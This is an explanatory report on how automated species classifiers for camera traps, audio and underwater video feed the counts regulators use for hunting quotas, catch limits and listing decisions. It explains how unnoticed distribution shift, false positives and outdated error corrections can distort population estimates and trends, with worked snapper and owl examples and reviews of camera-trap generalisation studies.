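# Automated wildlife and fish counts in regulation, and what happens when the classifier's conditions change unnoticed

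## How recordings become numbers that regulators use

Wildlife and fisheries agencies count animals to decide how many people may hunt or catch, where boats may fish, and which species need legal protection. People used to do nearly all of this counting from aircraft, from boats and on foot. Agencies now also use cameras and microphones, which record more than most agencies can review, so they have turned to classifiers, software that assigns a species or category to an image, a video frame or a stretch of sound. A classifier works best on recordings that resemble the ones its developers trained and tested it on. As recordings become less similar to those, its counts can become less accurate while still looking reasonable, and the errors carry over into decisions based on them.

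Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources estimates white-tailed deer numbers with a simulation model that runs on harvest data, and uses the results when it sets hunting rules for each permit area. A 2016 audit suggested checking the model against independent field data. *Using Camera Traps to Derive Density Estimates for White-Tailed Deer*, by Michel, Haroldson and colleagues, describes a pilot survey meant to supply such data. In July 2023, staff put up 30 cameras at random points on public land in one permit area in northeastern Minnesota. The cameras took a picture every five minutes, instead of only when something warm moved in front of them, as many camera traps do. By mid-September they had taken 489,517 pictures.

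MegaDetector is a program that draws a box around anything resembling an animal, a person or a vehicle and gives each box a score. It picked out the pictures that probably contained an animal, and three technicians then tagged each animal's species, sex and age. The processing took about 45 hours in all. It produced 197 detections of deer, 194 of them within the 54 days the analysis covered.

A "space-to-event" model converted those detections into a population estimate. It takes the camera views in random order and adds up the area they cover until a deer appears. The more deer there are, the smaller that area tends to be, and if deer are located independently of one another, their density is one divided by the average area searched. The model estimated 20,398 deer (95% confidence interval 17,699 to 23,510), so each detection accounts for about 105 deer in the total.

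### From sensor to estimate

Most programmes follow the same order, though some skip a step. A sensor makes a recording, a detector picks out the parts that may hold an animal, and a classifier gives each part a species name and a score. The agency chooses a confidence threshold, the score above which it accepts a detection, and people may review some or all of the accepted detections. The remaining detections become a count or a presence record, which shows whether the species was detected at a site in a given week. A statistical model converts these into an estimate for a whole region, which goes to whoever makes the decision.

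The choice of threshold can change the count substantially. Acharya, Guenther and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency and Accuracy Assessment of an Automated Image Classifier*, tested fish-recognition software for NOAA, the US ocean and fisheries agency. When they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the software's total for ten species fell from 3,057 fish to 1,923 in the same footage. A score of 0.8 also does not necessarily mean that the software is right eight times in ten. Score calibration is the agreement between a classifier's scores and how often it is right at each score, and an agency can only learn it by checking labels on its own recordings.

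The output depends on the sensor. A camera trap yields images per species, and one doe browsing in front of the lens can appear in a dozen. A sound recorder yields calls, often totalled per night. Software cuts the recording into short clips and scores each one, but ten calls may come from ten frogs or from one. In underwater video, fish swim out of view and back again. To avoid counting the same fish twice, analysts use MaxN, the largest number of a species visible in any one frame, which Acharya and colleagues took over 20 minutes of video. MaxN is a minimum, since two snappers that never appear in the same frame count as one.

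These figures don't give the number of animals, but agencies often use them as an abundance index, assuming that they rise and fall in proportion to population size. The assumed relationship is I = qN, where I is the index, N is the population size and q is a constant. The value of q depends on everything that affects whether an animal is recorded, including the camera's range, how often the animal calls and how many of its calls the software detects. If q changes, the index changes even if N stays the same.

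Presence records usually go into an occupancy model, which estimates the share of sites where a species is present, allowing for missed detections. If the species lives at a share ψ of the sites, and each week at an occupied site yields a detection with probability p, the chance that a site has no detections after K weeks is ψ(1 − p)^K + (1 − ψ). The first term covers sites where the species was present but missed every week, and the second covers sites where it was absent. The pattern of detections and misses at the other sites gives an estimate of p, which is used to estimate how many of the sites without detections probably had the species. The basic version of the model has no term for false detections, so a single wrong label at an empty site makes the model count that site as certainly occupied.

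### Measuring a classifier's errors

Three measures recur throughout this subject, and a deer-call classifier illustrates each of them. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) tested the classifier on 131 clips that contained a deer call and 988 that contained only background sound.

- **Recall** is the share of true occurrences of a species that the classifier finds. It found 129 of the 131 calls, or 98.5%.
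- **Precision** is the share of the classifier's detections of a species that are correct. It reported 134 calls, of which 129 were real, or 96.3%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of recordings without the species that the classifier marks as containing it. It marked 5 of the 988 background clips, or 0.5%.

Precision depends on how common the animal is, even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. About one test clip in nine held a call. In a forest where one clip in a thousand does, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce roughly five false detections for every correct one, and precision would drop to about 16%.

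Agencies do not always use these terms the same way, so their reports are easy to misread. Michel and colleagues give MegaDetector a "false positive rate" of 98.3% on 1.36 million Minnesota pictures from 2021. That figure appears to be the share of flagged pictures that held no animal, which is one minus precision. The false-positive rate as defined above, the share of empty pictures that were flagged, would be nearer 4%, because the program spared staff from reviewing about 96% of the pictures.

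Accuracy figures also depend on which part of the chain was tested. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests a classifier for African mammals. On images already cropped to the animal, it scored 0.991 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When MegaDetector had to find the animals first, the whole system's precision was 0.887 and its recall was 0.951. On images from other collections, it named the species correctly about 90% of the time. The errors clustered in certain pairs of species: 93 images of impala were labelled common duiker, 90 of spotted hyena were labelled jackal, and 76 of aardvark were labelled giant pangolin, an endangered species. Errors like the last one can make a rare species appear to have a population that does not exist.

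### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. The two main forms are covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift is a change in how the recordings look or sound. For example, if an agency buys cameras with a different infrared flash, foxes at night may appear paler than any fox in the training images. Label shift is a change in how common each species is, while each still looks and sounds the same. If wolves become rarer and coyotes more common, a larger share of the animals labelled "wolf" will really be coyotes. Either form is a silent shift if it lowers accuracy without causing an error message or visibly odd output. For example, if grass grows in front of the lenses and the detector misses half the fawns, the agency may wrongly record a poor year for fawns.

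Researchers can separate the two forms in an experiment. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses camera-trap images that already differ in lighting, angle and background from one camera to the next, and in a separate test changes the species proportions as well. In the field, the two forms tend to occur together. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 fixed cameras and found pronounced changes in both the backgrounds and the mix of species between successive periods, typically of about a month. Almost any model will lose some accuracy when moved to a site with new cameras and new vegetation, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), regardless of the accuracy its developers measured on their own test images.

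An agency can miss a change in the classifier's conditions because the output is still a number. A classifier trained to recognize forty species will usually give an unfamiliar animal one of those forty names, sometimes with a high score. The agency also has no true count to check the number against, which is why it uses cameras. Michel and colleagues judged their Minnesota estimate of about 20 deer per square mile "biologically reasonable" and observed that it was closer to the simulation model's estimate than an earlier camera estimate of under 2 had been. But the survey was meant to check that model, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the cameras were right.

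Statistical precision does not help much either. The Minnesota estimate had a coefficient of variation (its standard error as a share of the estimate) of 7%, and the agency had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 15%. If the detector had missed a third of the deer, about 129 detections would have remained, and the estimate would have dropped to about 13,600 deer. The coefficient of variation in a model of this kind is roughly one over the square root of the number of detections, so it would have risen only to about 9%, and the survey would still have passed. A biologist could have attributed the lower figure to a hard winter or wolves, because a real decline would look the same.

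Some wrong numbers have causes other than the classifier, and better training images would not fix them. A statistical model can fail even when the labels are as accurate as their developers promised, for example if it is an occupancy model that assumes no false detections and the labels contain a few. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026), a study of deer body condition, warns that statistical methods not built for AI output can lead to misinformed management decisions. A series of counts can also jump because the agency changed its counting method, such as from aircraft to cameras, even if both methods work correctly. The usual safeguard is an overlap study, in which the agency runs the old and new methods side by side so that their results can be put on one scale.

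### Empty pictures and species names

In Minnesota, the software only set aside pictures that seemed empty, and people identified the animals in the rest. *Camera-Based Estimation of Statewide Wolf Abundance in Idaho* (Thompson, Hurley and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar division of work in Idaho's wolf survey, where staff review every image in which MegaDetector scores an object at 0.8 or higher. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss, but nobody opens a picture if the software misses the animal in it. A shift in the detector's performance can therefore make the count too low, but can hardly make it too high.

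Software whose species labels go straight into the count has no such protection. It can miss animals, count ones that aren't there, or assign them to the wrong species. These errors may partly cancel in the total but still make the count for each species wrong. Acharya and colleagues tested fish software that identifies the species itself. They advise against using its raw output for now, and want substantial human checking before the results inform management.

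Human reviewers also miss animals. When Minnesota staff ran their 2021 pictures through MegaDetector, they found 34 deer detections in one study area that reviewers had missed during six months of work. The estimated density there rose only from 1.6 to 1.7 deer per square mile, but the missed detections are a reason not to assume human labels are correct when testing a machine against them.

### The decisions and the law

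Catch limits for fish come from stock assessments, which are model-based estimates of fish populations. Video counts are one input to these assessments. For example, scientists assess snapper and grouper partly with footage from the Gulf reef-fish survey, which collects about 1,000 hours of it a year, according to a NOAA Fisheries estimate. Managers may also close a fishery when the catch reaches its limit, or close an area to protect a vulnerable species. Some of the evidence for these closures can come from electronic monitoring, in which cameras and sensors on fishing vessels record the catch for later review.

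Hunting quotas tend to depend less directly on camera data. In Wisconsin, summer trail-camera photos contribute to an estimate of the number of fawns per doe in each county. That ratio is one input to a formula for the size of the deer population, and county advisory councils start from the result when they recommend a harvest, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR). The DNR writes in a review of the project that the councils have had camera data since 2017, alongside two other surveys of fawns and does. An error in the photos would be diluted before it reached the quota, by an amount that depends on the weight each survey gets.

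A listing decision formally determines whether a species is legally protected as threatened or endangered. In the United States, the Endangered Species Act requires the government to make this decision "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available" (U.S. Code, *Determination of endangered species and threatened species*). The government may delay its final decision by up to six months to collect more data if there is substantial disagreement about whether the existing data are sufficient or accurate, but it need not wait for perfect data. In a case about the Queen Charlotte goshawk, the D.C. Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, noted that the two sides mainly disputed how to interpret the best available data, not whether such data existed. Another appeals court held in 2004 that the duty to use the best available data does not require an agency to carry out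 new studies when the existing evidence allows a determination (reproduced in Go Syfert's *SW Ctr Bio Divrsty v. Babbitt, Bruce*).

The role of economics in listing is less settled. The agencies' regulations bar them from considering economic impacts when they list a species. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the agencies removed that language in 2019 and restored it in 2024. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed removing it again in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2025). The final rules of July 2026 that Fortozo (2026) describes in *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms* instead cover protections for threatened species and the designation of critical habitat.

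For fishing in federal waters, the Magnuson-Stevens Act requires conservation and management measures to be based on the best scientific information available. Like the Endangered Species Act, it sets no minimum recall or precision. A count from a classifier that has lost accuracy may still be the best available, especially if nobody has noticed the loss. Neither law governs the deer quotas in Minnesota and Wisconsin, which the states set themselves.

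## How classification errors distort counts and trends

Suppose a fisheries agency films a reef and cuts the footage into 100,000 short clips. A classifier marks every clip that seems to contain a red snapper, and the agency uses the number of marked clips as its abundance index. If half the snapper disappear, about half as many clips will contain one, so the index should also halve. Whether it does depends on the classifier's recall and false-positive rate. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any count of this kind.

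### The count equation

Let M be the number of clips and N the number that really contain a red snapper (here N counts clips, not fish). The classifier finds a share r of those N clips, where r is its recall, which gives rN correct detections. The other M − N clips have no red snapper, and the classifier wrongly marks a share f of them, where f is its false-positive rate. That adds f(M − N) false detections, so the total number of detections is

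A = rN + f(M − N)

If a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 processes 100,000 clips, 2,000 of which contain snapper, it makes 1,600 correct detections and 980 false ones. The total is 2,580, and precision is 62%. If the number of clips with snapper then falls to 1,000, correct detections halve to 800, but false ones rise slightly to 990 because more clips lack snapper. The total falls to 1,790. A 50% decline in clips with snapper therefore appears as a 31% decline in detections, and precision drops to 45%, even though the classifier's recall and false-positive rate have not changed.

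False detections set a minimum count. If every snapper vanished, the classifier would still report 1,000 detections a year. Rewriting the equation as A = fM + (r − f)N separates this minimum, fM, from the part that varies with the number of snapper. It follows that the percentage change in detections is roughly the true percentage change multiplied by the initial precision. Here the initial precision is 62%, so a 50% change in snapper numbers changes detections by about 31%.

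As with the deer calls, the error is proportionally larger when the target is rare, because the number of false positives stays about the same while the number of real detections falls. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same equation to online content that breaks the rules. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and recall is 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured frequency 90% too high.

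### Correcting the count

An agency that knows r and f can solve the equation for N:

N = (A − fM) / (r − f)

The numerator subtracts the floor, and the denominator allows for the snapper that the classifier missed. With 2,580 detections, the corrected count is (2,580 − 1,000) / 0.79 = 2,000 clips. With 1,790 detections, it is 1,000 clips. The correction therefore recovers the full 50% decline.

Several fields have arrived at this formula separately. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Computer scientists call it "adjusted classify and count". Moreo (2025) writes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that machine-learning researchers rediscovered it in 2018 under another name.

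The correction can go wrong even when nothing has shifted. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate turns negative whenever the share of clips with a detection is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, f. The estimate is also very sensitive to f, because the agency multiplies f by all 100,000 clips. In the snapper example, an error of 0.001 in f moves the estimate by about 124 clips, which is tolerable if the true number is 2,000 but exceeds the true number if it is 100. If the agency had measured f by finding 10 false detections in 1,000 clips without snapper, its estimate of 2,000 would be uncertain by nearly 800 clips in either direction from that source alone. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, concludes that for something found in about one record in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless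 the false-positive rate is almost zero.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers f, but it lowers r as well. The correction divides by r − f, so a small difference between them magnifies every other error. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes ways to choose a threshold that makes the correction more stable. *Improving ecological inference*, the study of deer body condition, warns that discarding low-confidence detections can eliminate entire survey sites and bias the results if confidence is related to what the biologists are measuring. For example, if snapper are hardest to recognize in murky water, a strict threshold will make murky reefs look emptier than they are.

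### Corrections with outdated error rates

Suppose instead that the number of snapper stays constant, at 2,000 clips, but the agency replaces its recorders. The new recorders compress the video more heavily, so fish at the edge of view blur into the background and recall falls to 0.6. The false-positive rate stays at 0.01. The classifier now makes 1,200 correct detections and 980 false ones, for a total of 2,180. The index has dropped by 16% with no change in the number of snapper.

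A careful agency might correct the count using the error rates from its original validation. This would give (2,180 − 1,000) / 0.79, or about 1,494 clips, a decline of 25%. The correction makes the false decline larger because it subtracts the false detections, which did not depend on recall, and leaves only the part of the count that the new recorder had reduced. But leaving the count uncorrected is not safe either, because a real 50% decline would have appeared as only a 31% decline.

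If the true rates have become r′ and f′ but the agency still uses r and f, its estimate will be

[(r′ − f′)N + (f′ − f)M] / (r − f)

A change in the false-positive rate is dangerous because the second term multiplies it by all M clips, most of which contain no snapper. If f rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and recall stays at 0.8, the raw count rises by 38% and the corrected count by 62%, again with no change in the number of fish.

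A shift can also hide a real decline. Suppose the number of clips with snapper falls from 2,000 to 1,000 in the same year that f rises from 0.01 to 0.018. The classifier makes 800 correct detections and 1,782 false ones, a total of 2,582, which is two more than before. The old correction gives about 2,003, so the raw and corrected indexes both stay flat even though the number of clips with snapper has halved.

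Plankton and coral surveys suggest that these problems occur in practice. In *Quantification in-the-wild*, Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on 3.3 million plankton images from an instrument off Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, and tested it on 21 randomly chosen hours from the following year. Mostly the mix of species had changed, and correcting the counts with the known error rates made them considerably more accurate. They then did the same with photographs of Caribbean reefs, where the corals themselves looked different from place to place. They found that the corrections there "corrupt the results" and that counting the classifier's labels without correction worked better.

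*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) reported a similar result for lake plankton. None of the adjusted-count methods it tested beat plain counting on ten samples kept separate from the training data. Classification accuracy on those samples was lower than the change in species mix could explain, so the appearance of the images must have changed too.

The correction is therefore reliable under label shift, as long as r and f stay the same, and unreliable under covariate shift. It requires members of each class to look the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that this requirement is hard to meet or verify in practice. Nobody can tell from the detections alone whether the condition holds, so the agency must get new error rates from somewhere else, usually by having people check a sample of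 the new clips.

### When a constant error cancels out

Agencies often argue that a classifier's errors don't matter for trends because the same errors occur every year. This is true if the classifier has no false positives and its recall is constant. The count is then rN, where r is recall and N is the true number, and r cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. If such a classifier misses 40% of snapper every year, a 50% decline in snapper will still appear as a 50% decline in the count.

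The floor that false positives add to the counts cancels only when the agency subtracts one year's count from another's. The difference between the two snapper counts is 2,580 − 1,790 = 790, which is 0.79 times the true difference of 1,000. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, also derives that when two samples have equal error rates, the additive error disappears from their difference, which shrinks by a constant factor. But agencies usually report percentage changes, where the floor does not cancel.

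The number of clips has to stay the same as well. If the agency adds recorders on sand flats where red snapper never go, M might rise to 150,000 while N stays at 2,000. Detections would rise by 19% to 3,080, entirely because of false positives in the new footage. Dividing by M would not fix the index, because detections per clip would fall by about 20%. To measure a trend, the agency would need to compare the same sites each year or correct for false positives.

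Errors that change once and then stay constant leave a break in the series. After the recorder change, the old correction gives about 75% of the true number every year, as long as recall stays at its new level and f has not changed. Percentage changes will be wrong only between years on opposite sides of the changeover. The agency can fix the whole series if it knows the date and size of the break. A slow change is harder to spot. If algae or worn seals reduced recall from 0.8 to 0.6 over ten years, the corrected index would decline by about 3% a year, as it might under moderate fishing pressure.

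### Several species at once

The equation so far has put everything other than red snapper into one category, with a single false-positive rate. But a clip of vermilion snapper, a smaller red fish, is much more likely to fool the classifier than a clip of bare rock. Suppose that 9,000 of the 100,000 clips contain vermilion snapper, 89,000 contain neither species, and none contain both. A confusion matrix is a table of how often the classifier gives each species each possible label:

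| Label given | Clips of red snapper | Clips of vermilion snapper | Clips of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red snapper | 80% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Vermilion snapper | 15% | 80% | 0.41% |
| Neither | 5% | 10% | 99.5% |

Of the 980 false detections of red snapper, 900 come from vermilion snapper and 80 from everything else. The false-positive rate of 1% is an average over these two groups, so it depends on how many vermilion snapper there are. If the number of vermilion snapper clips doubles to 18,000, false detections rise to 1,872 and the false-positive rate rises to 1.9%. The red snapper index then rises by 35%, or by 56% if the agency applies the one-species correction with the old false-positive rate. This is pure label shift, because the recorders, the classifier and the appearance of both fish are unchanged. The simple correction still fails because the increase in vermilion snapper has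 raised the false-positive rate for red snapper.

The confusion matrix solves this, since each column gives the fractions of one kind of clip that receive each label, and these stay the same when the proportions of clips change. If A is the list of detections under each label, N is the list of true numbers and C is the matrix, then A = CN, which is the count equation with one line per label. To correct the counts, the agency inverts the matrix and calculates N = C⁻¹A. After the vermilion snapper double, the classifier labels 3,472 clips as red snapper, 15,028 as vermilion snapper and 81,500 as neither. Multiplying these counts by the inverted matrix gives the true numbers, which are 2,000, 18,000 and 80,000.

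Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give three conditions for this correction to work. Each species must look the same as it did in the data used to build the matrix. That data must include every species the classifier is used on. The matrix's columns must also be linearly independent, meaning that no species' pattern of labels can be reproduced by mixing the patterns of the others. If the classifier cannot distinguish two species at all, their columns are identical, the matrix has no inverse, and the labels contain no information about how the two species' combined total divides between them.

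Even when a confusion matrix can be inverted, the corrected counts can be nearly useless. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 55% of the images of each of two similar mouse species and mistakes the rest for the other species. With 1,000 images of each, it should produce about 1,000 labels of each. If chance moves 30 labels from the second species to the first, the correction will report 1,300 of the first and 700 of the second, turning a 3% fluctuation in the labels into a 30% error in the estimates. Beijbom and colleagues avoided inverting their full matrices, which had more than 30 categories each, and corrected one category at a time, which again relies on the averaged false-positive rate.

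The requirement that the data include every species is the easiest one to break without noticing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, left some plankton categories out of a classifier's training and then tested it on images of them. In the main dataset, the classifier gave 28% of these unfamiliar images a known name with a confidence above 0.90. The errors fell unevenly across the known categories. For example, the classifier mostly labelled bivalves as gastropods, so an increase in bivalves would be counted as an increase in gastropods. A confusion matrix built from the known categories could not correct this, because it would have no column for bivalves.

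Rejecting images that the classifier labels with low confidence, the obvious remedy, can also distort the count. Chen and colleagues found that the threshold that best separated known images from unfamiliar ones kept only 43% of the known plankton. A threshold chosen to reproduce the mix of species kept 92%, and the error in the estimated mix fell from 0.50 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing this second threshold depends on having test samples that resemble the water where the instrument will be used.

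### False positives in presence records

Presence records are more vulnerable to false detections than counts are. A false detection adds one to a count of thousands, but it can change a site from empty to occupied. If a classifier falsely reports an owl on 1% of nights at a site with no owls, and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 60 nights is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. After 120 nights it is about 70%. Longer surveys, the normal remedy for missed animals, increase this risk.

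Even a 1% chance of a false positive per night is a hard standard for a sound classifier to meet. If a night's recording is divided into 1,000 clips, the classifier needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 clips. US bat surveys address this problem by applying a likelihood test to each night's calls.

Suppose 20 of 100 sites have owls, and the classifier correctly detects them there on 30% of nights. After 60 nights, it will have reported owls at all 20 occupied sites and at about 36 of the 80 empty ones. The basic occupancy model assumes that no detection is false, so it estimates that owls occupy 56% of the sites. It also estimates that owls are detected there on only about 12% of nights, because it averages the occupied sites with the empty ones that had one or two false reports. If the owls disappear from half of their 20 sites, the occupancy estimate drops only from about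 56% to 51%.

If there were no owls at any of the 100 sites, about 45 sites would still have a false report, most of them just one. Owls living at every site and detected on 1% of nights would produce the same pattern. Because the model allows for missed animals, it will tend to estimate that owls are everywhere but rarely detected.

Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 50 sites and 20 visits (*A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, 2025). They set the false-positive probability at 10% or 50% per visit, far higher than in the owl example. The standard occupancy model's estimates were typically wrong by 40 to 52 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true occupancy less than 5% of the time. A model that used the classifier's confidence scores to allow for false detections was wrong by 7 to 18 points,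 but it failed to reach a stable solution in 10% to 30% of runs. They also tested both models on recordings of five farmland birds in Germany. Only the new model fitted the data acceptably for all five species, but it was no better at predicting where human observers had found the birds.

Studies based on people's observations show a similar bias, but its size varies widely. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* reports an average false detection rate of 4.3% for pika calls, ranging from 0.5% to 8.6% across sites. Ignoring these errors raised estimated occupancy by 9%. The surveyors had probably identified the calls correctly but heard animals outside the site, which a sound recorder could pick up just as easily. The effect was much larger for wolves in *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*, which used reports from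 the public. The standard model put occupancy near 100% in medium and good habitat. In poor habitat, which made up most of the study area, it showed wolves spreading rapidly, whereas the model that allowed for false reports estimated very few there.

Classifier errors do not always do this much damage. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which occupancy results remained reliable despite these errors and others in which they did not. It also notes that the guidance for the IUCN Red List, the main international list of threatened species, accepts occupancy models for assessing extinction risk. An inflated estimate could therefore make a species look safer than it is. The owl example shows that errors are a concern when most sites are empty, surveys are long, and nobody checks the detections that are the only reason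 a site counts as occupied.

### From count to catch limit

In the red snapper example, suppose the agency sets the catch limit at 20% of the estimated stock. The 2,000 clips in the first year correspond to a stock of 10,000 tonnes, so the limit is 2,000 tonnes. In later years, the agency scales the stock estimate up or down with the index, so any percentage error in the index becomes the same percentage error in the limit.

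| What happened | True stock (tonnes) | Estimated stock | Catch limit | Share of true stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| New recorder, raw count | 10,000 | 8,450 | 1,690 | 17% |
| New recorder, count corrected with old rates | 10,000 | 7,468 | 1,494 | 15% |
| Stock halves, raw count | 5,000 | 6,938 | 1,388 | 28% |
| Stock halves and false-positive rate rises to 1.8%, either count | 5,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 | 40% |

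If the agency uses the outdated correction with the new recorder, the fishing fleet loses about 500 tonnes of catch a year. The snapper are safe, but the fishers have no way to show that the decline is false. The last two rows are worse for the fish because the limit falls too little when the stock halves. The fleet is then allowed to take 28% or 40% of the remaining fish under a rule meant to hold it to 20%.

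Real catch limits rarely depend this directly on video, which is only one input to a stock assessment. If an assessment averaged the video index with another index that showed no change, the false decline of 25% would shrink to about 13%. But other features of a catch rule can magnify the error. If the agency closed the fishery whenever the estimate fell below 7,500 tonnes, the false estimate of 7,468 tonnes would close a healthy fishery.

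Errors can also build up from one year to the next, because each limit affects the stock the agency counts afterwards. After the real decline in the fourth row, precision is down to 45%, so further losses reduce the raw count even less. If heavy fishing halved the stock again, to 2,500 tonnes, detections would fall by only another 22%. The agency would then estimate the stock at about 5,400 tonnes and allow a catch of 1,081 tonnes, or 43% of the remaining fish.

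## Experiments with camera-trap classifiers at new sites and later dates

In the snapper example, a new recorder reduced the classifier's recall from 0.8 to 0.6. Those figures were invented, but camera-trap researchers have measured changes at least that large by testing classifiers on images from cameras or months that were not in the training data.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) set the pattern for these tests. The dataset contained 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images taken by the same ten on other days and on images from nine new cameras. It named the wrong species in 19% of animal pictures from the training cameras and 41% from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so label shift probably did not cause the difference.

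The iWildCam competitions, which began the same year, made this kind of test standard. According to Jeon and colleagues, the organizers put all of each camera's images in either the training set or the test set. Researchers still use the 2018 images, for example in *WildIng* (2026), a study of classifiers that have to work in more than one part of the world.

### Backgrounds and random splits

A camera trap photographs the same scene for months. If one camera overlooks a rocky gully where nearly every animal is a coyote, a classifier can label most of its pictures correctly by recognizing the rocks. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the labels, and at that camera the rocks predict "coyote" about as well as the animal's ears do. The classifier can then fail at another camera, where the rocks are different or the animals are bobcats.

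Developers often miss this because they choose their test images at random from the same collection as the training images. Both sets then show the same backgrounds, and often the same animal on the same visit, since many cameras take a burst of pictures within a few seconds. A classifier can score well on such a test by matching each picture to a nearly identical one in the training set.

Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, measured the effect with images from Malaysian Borneo. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The average F1 was 0.76 when the same cameras supplied both training and test images, with each burst kept entirely in one set or the other, and 0.32 when the test images came from new cameras in the same type of habitat. The comparison is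 rough because they selected the species slightly differently for the two tests, but most of the first score seems to have depended on familiar cameras.

Training and test images are hard to keep separate, even for a developer who tries. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) grouped the images for a British classifier by visit and by visual similarity before dividing them, but about one in six test images still shared a camera view with a training image. He then tested the classifier on a separate citizen-science collection and found that 1,039 of its 21,640 images were already in his archive. After he removed them and the rest of their sequences, the F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.99 on his own test images. The lower score also includes mistakes by the detector that finds the animals.

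*Democratising Camera Trap AI* reports a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.965 for another British model, on images from the same pool of cameras as the training set. It leaves testing at new sites to future work. Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency now uses that model to monitor grey squirrels with about ten cameras, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*. The agency cannot tell from the published recall what share of squirrels the model misses at those cameras.

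The loss at new sites is not always severe. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* also cites a model trained on US images that was 82% accurate in Canada, and one in Gabon that was 90% accurate at 227 separate camera stations.

### When the habitat changes

The background can also change around a fixed camera, for example when loggers clear the forest. Norman and colleagues sorted their Borneo cameras into five levels of disturbance, from undisturbed forest to open ground. A classifier trained on one level had an average F1 of 0.32 at new cameras on that level and 0.27 at new cameras on the other levels. Moving to a new camera lowered F1 much more than also changing the level of disturbance did.

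Training on four levels instead of one, with the same total number of images, raised the score on the remaining level from 0.27 to 0.41. The improvement came from more varied backgrounds, which an agency can get by choosing its training sites carefully.

The study compared different places and did not follow one forest through logging, so it is only indirect evidence about change over time. But it suggests that a classifier trained in intact forest may miss more animals if an agency keeps using it after logging, and the agency could then blame the logging for a decline that did not happen.

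### The same cameras over time

Agencies often leave cameras in place for years. Jeon and colleagues built a benchmark for that situation, StreamTrap, using 546 cameras from 17 public datasets. It has more than 3.2 million images from five continents, according to their project page. They divided each camera's record into 30-day periods and merged any period that had fewer than 200 images with a neighbouring one. A classifier could learn from every period up to a given date and then had to label images from the next period.

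Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text that can recognize more than 800,000 species. It needs no local training. It converts a picture and each candidate species name into lists of numbers, then picks the name whose numbers best match the picture's. They measured accuracy separately for each species and averaged across species, so a rare species counted as much as a common one.

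BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras but only 50% to 80% accurate at 162 others. An agency could not easily tell in advance which group a camera would fall into. The model's average confidence at a camera was only a rough guide to its accuracy there.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on labelled pictures from the camera in question. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies:

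| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No local training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past periods | 53.2% |
| Adjusted retraining on past periods | 82.2% |
| Adjusted retraining on all periods, including later ones | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66% to 11%.

One reason is that a few species dominate the pictures. At an average camera, the two most common species account for about 4,500 images, or about 71% of the total, while the two rarest account for about 49 images. Ordinary training gives every picture equal weight, so the model can reduce its errors by guessing a common species whenever it is unsure. The model also lowers its scores for species missing from the recent pictures. If a camera records no bears all winter, for example, a model retrained in March may fail to recognize them in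 April.

Shifts in the mix of species between periods add to the problem. At one camera, about 39% of the pictures in a typical period would have had to show a different species to match the mix in the following period, compared with only 6% at another. But change over time does not fully explain the problem. Jeon and colleagues found that ordinary retraining, even with pictures from all periods, gave worse results than no retraining at 214 of the 546 cameras.

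Their adjusted version combines two existing techniques. Balanced softmax multiplies each species' score during training by the number of training pictures of that species. The multiplier accounts for how common the species is, so the model has to learn from what the animals look like. It is removed when the model labels new pictures. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, which protects what the model had already learned. Neither technique alone improved accuracy by as much as one percentage point, but together they raised it from 85.9% to 90.3% in a test that used training pictures from all periods.

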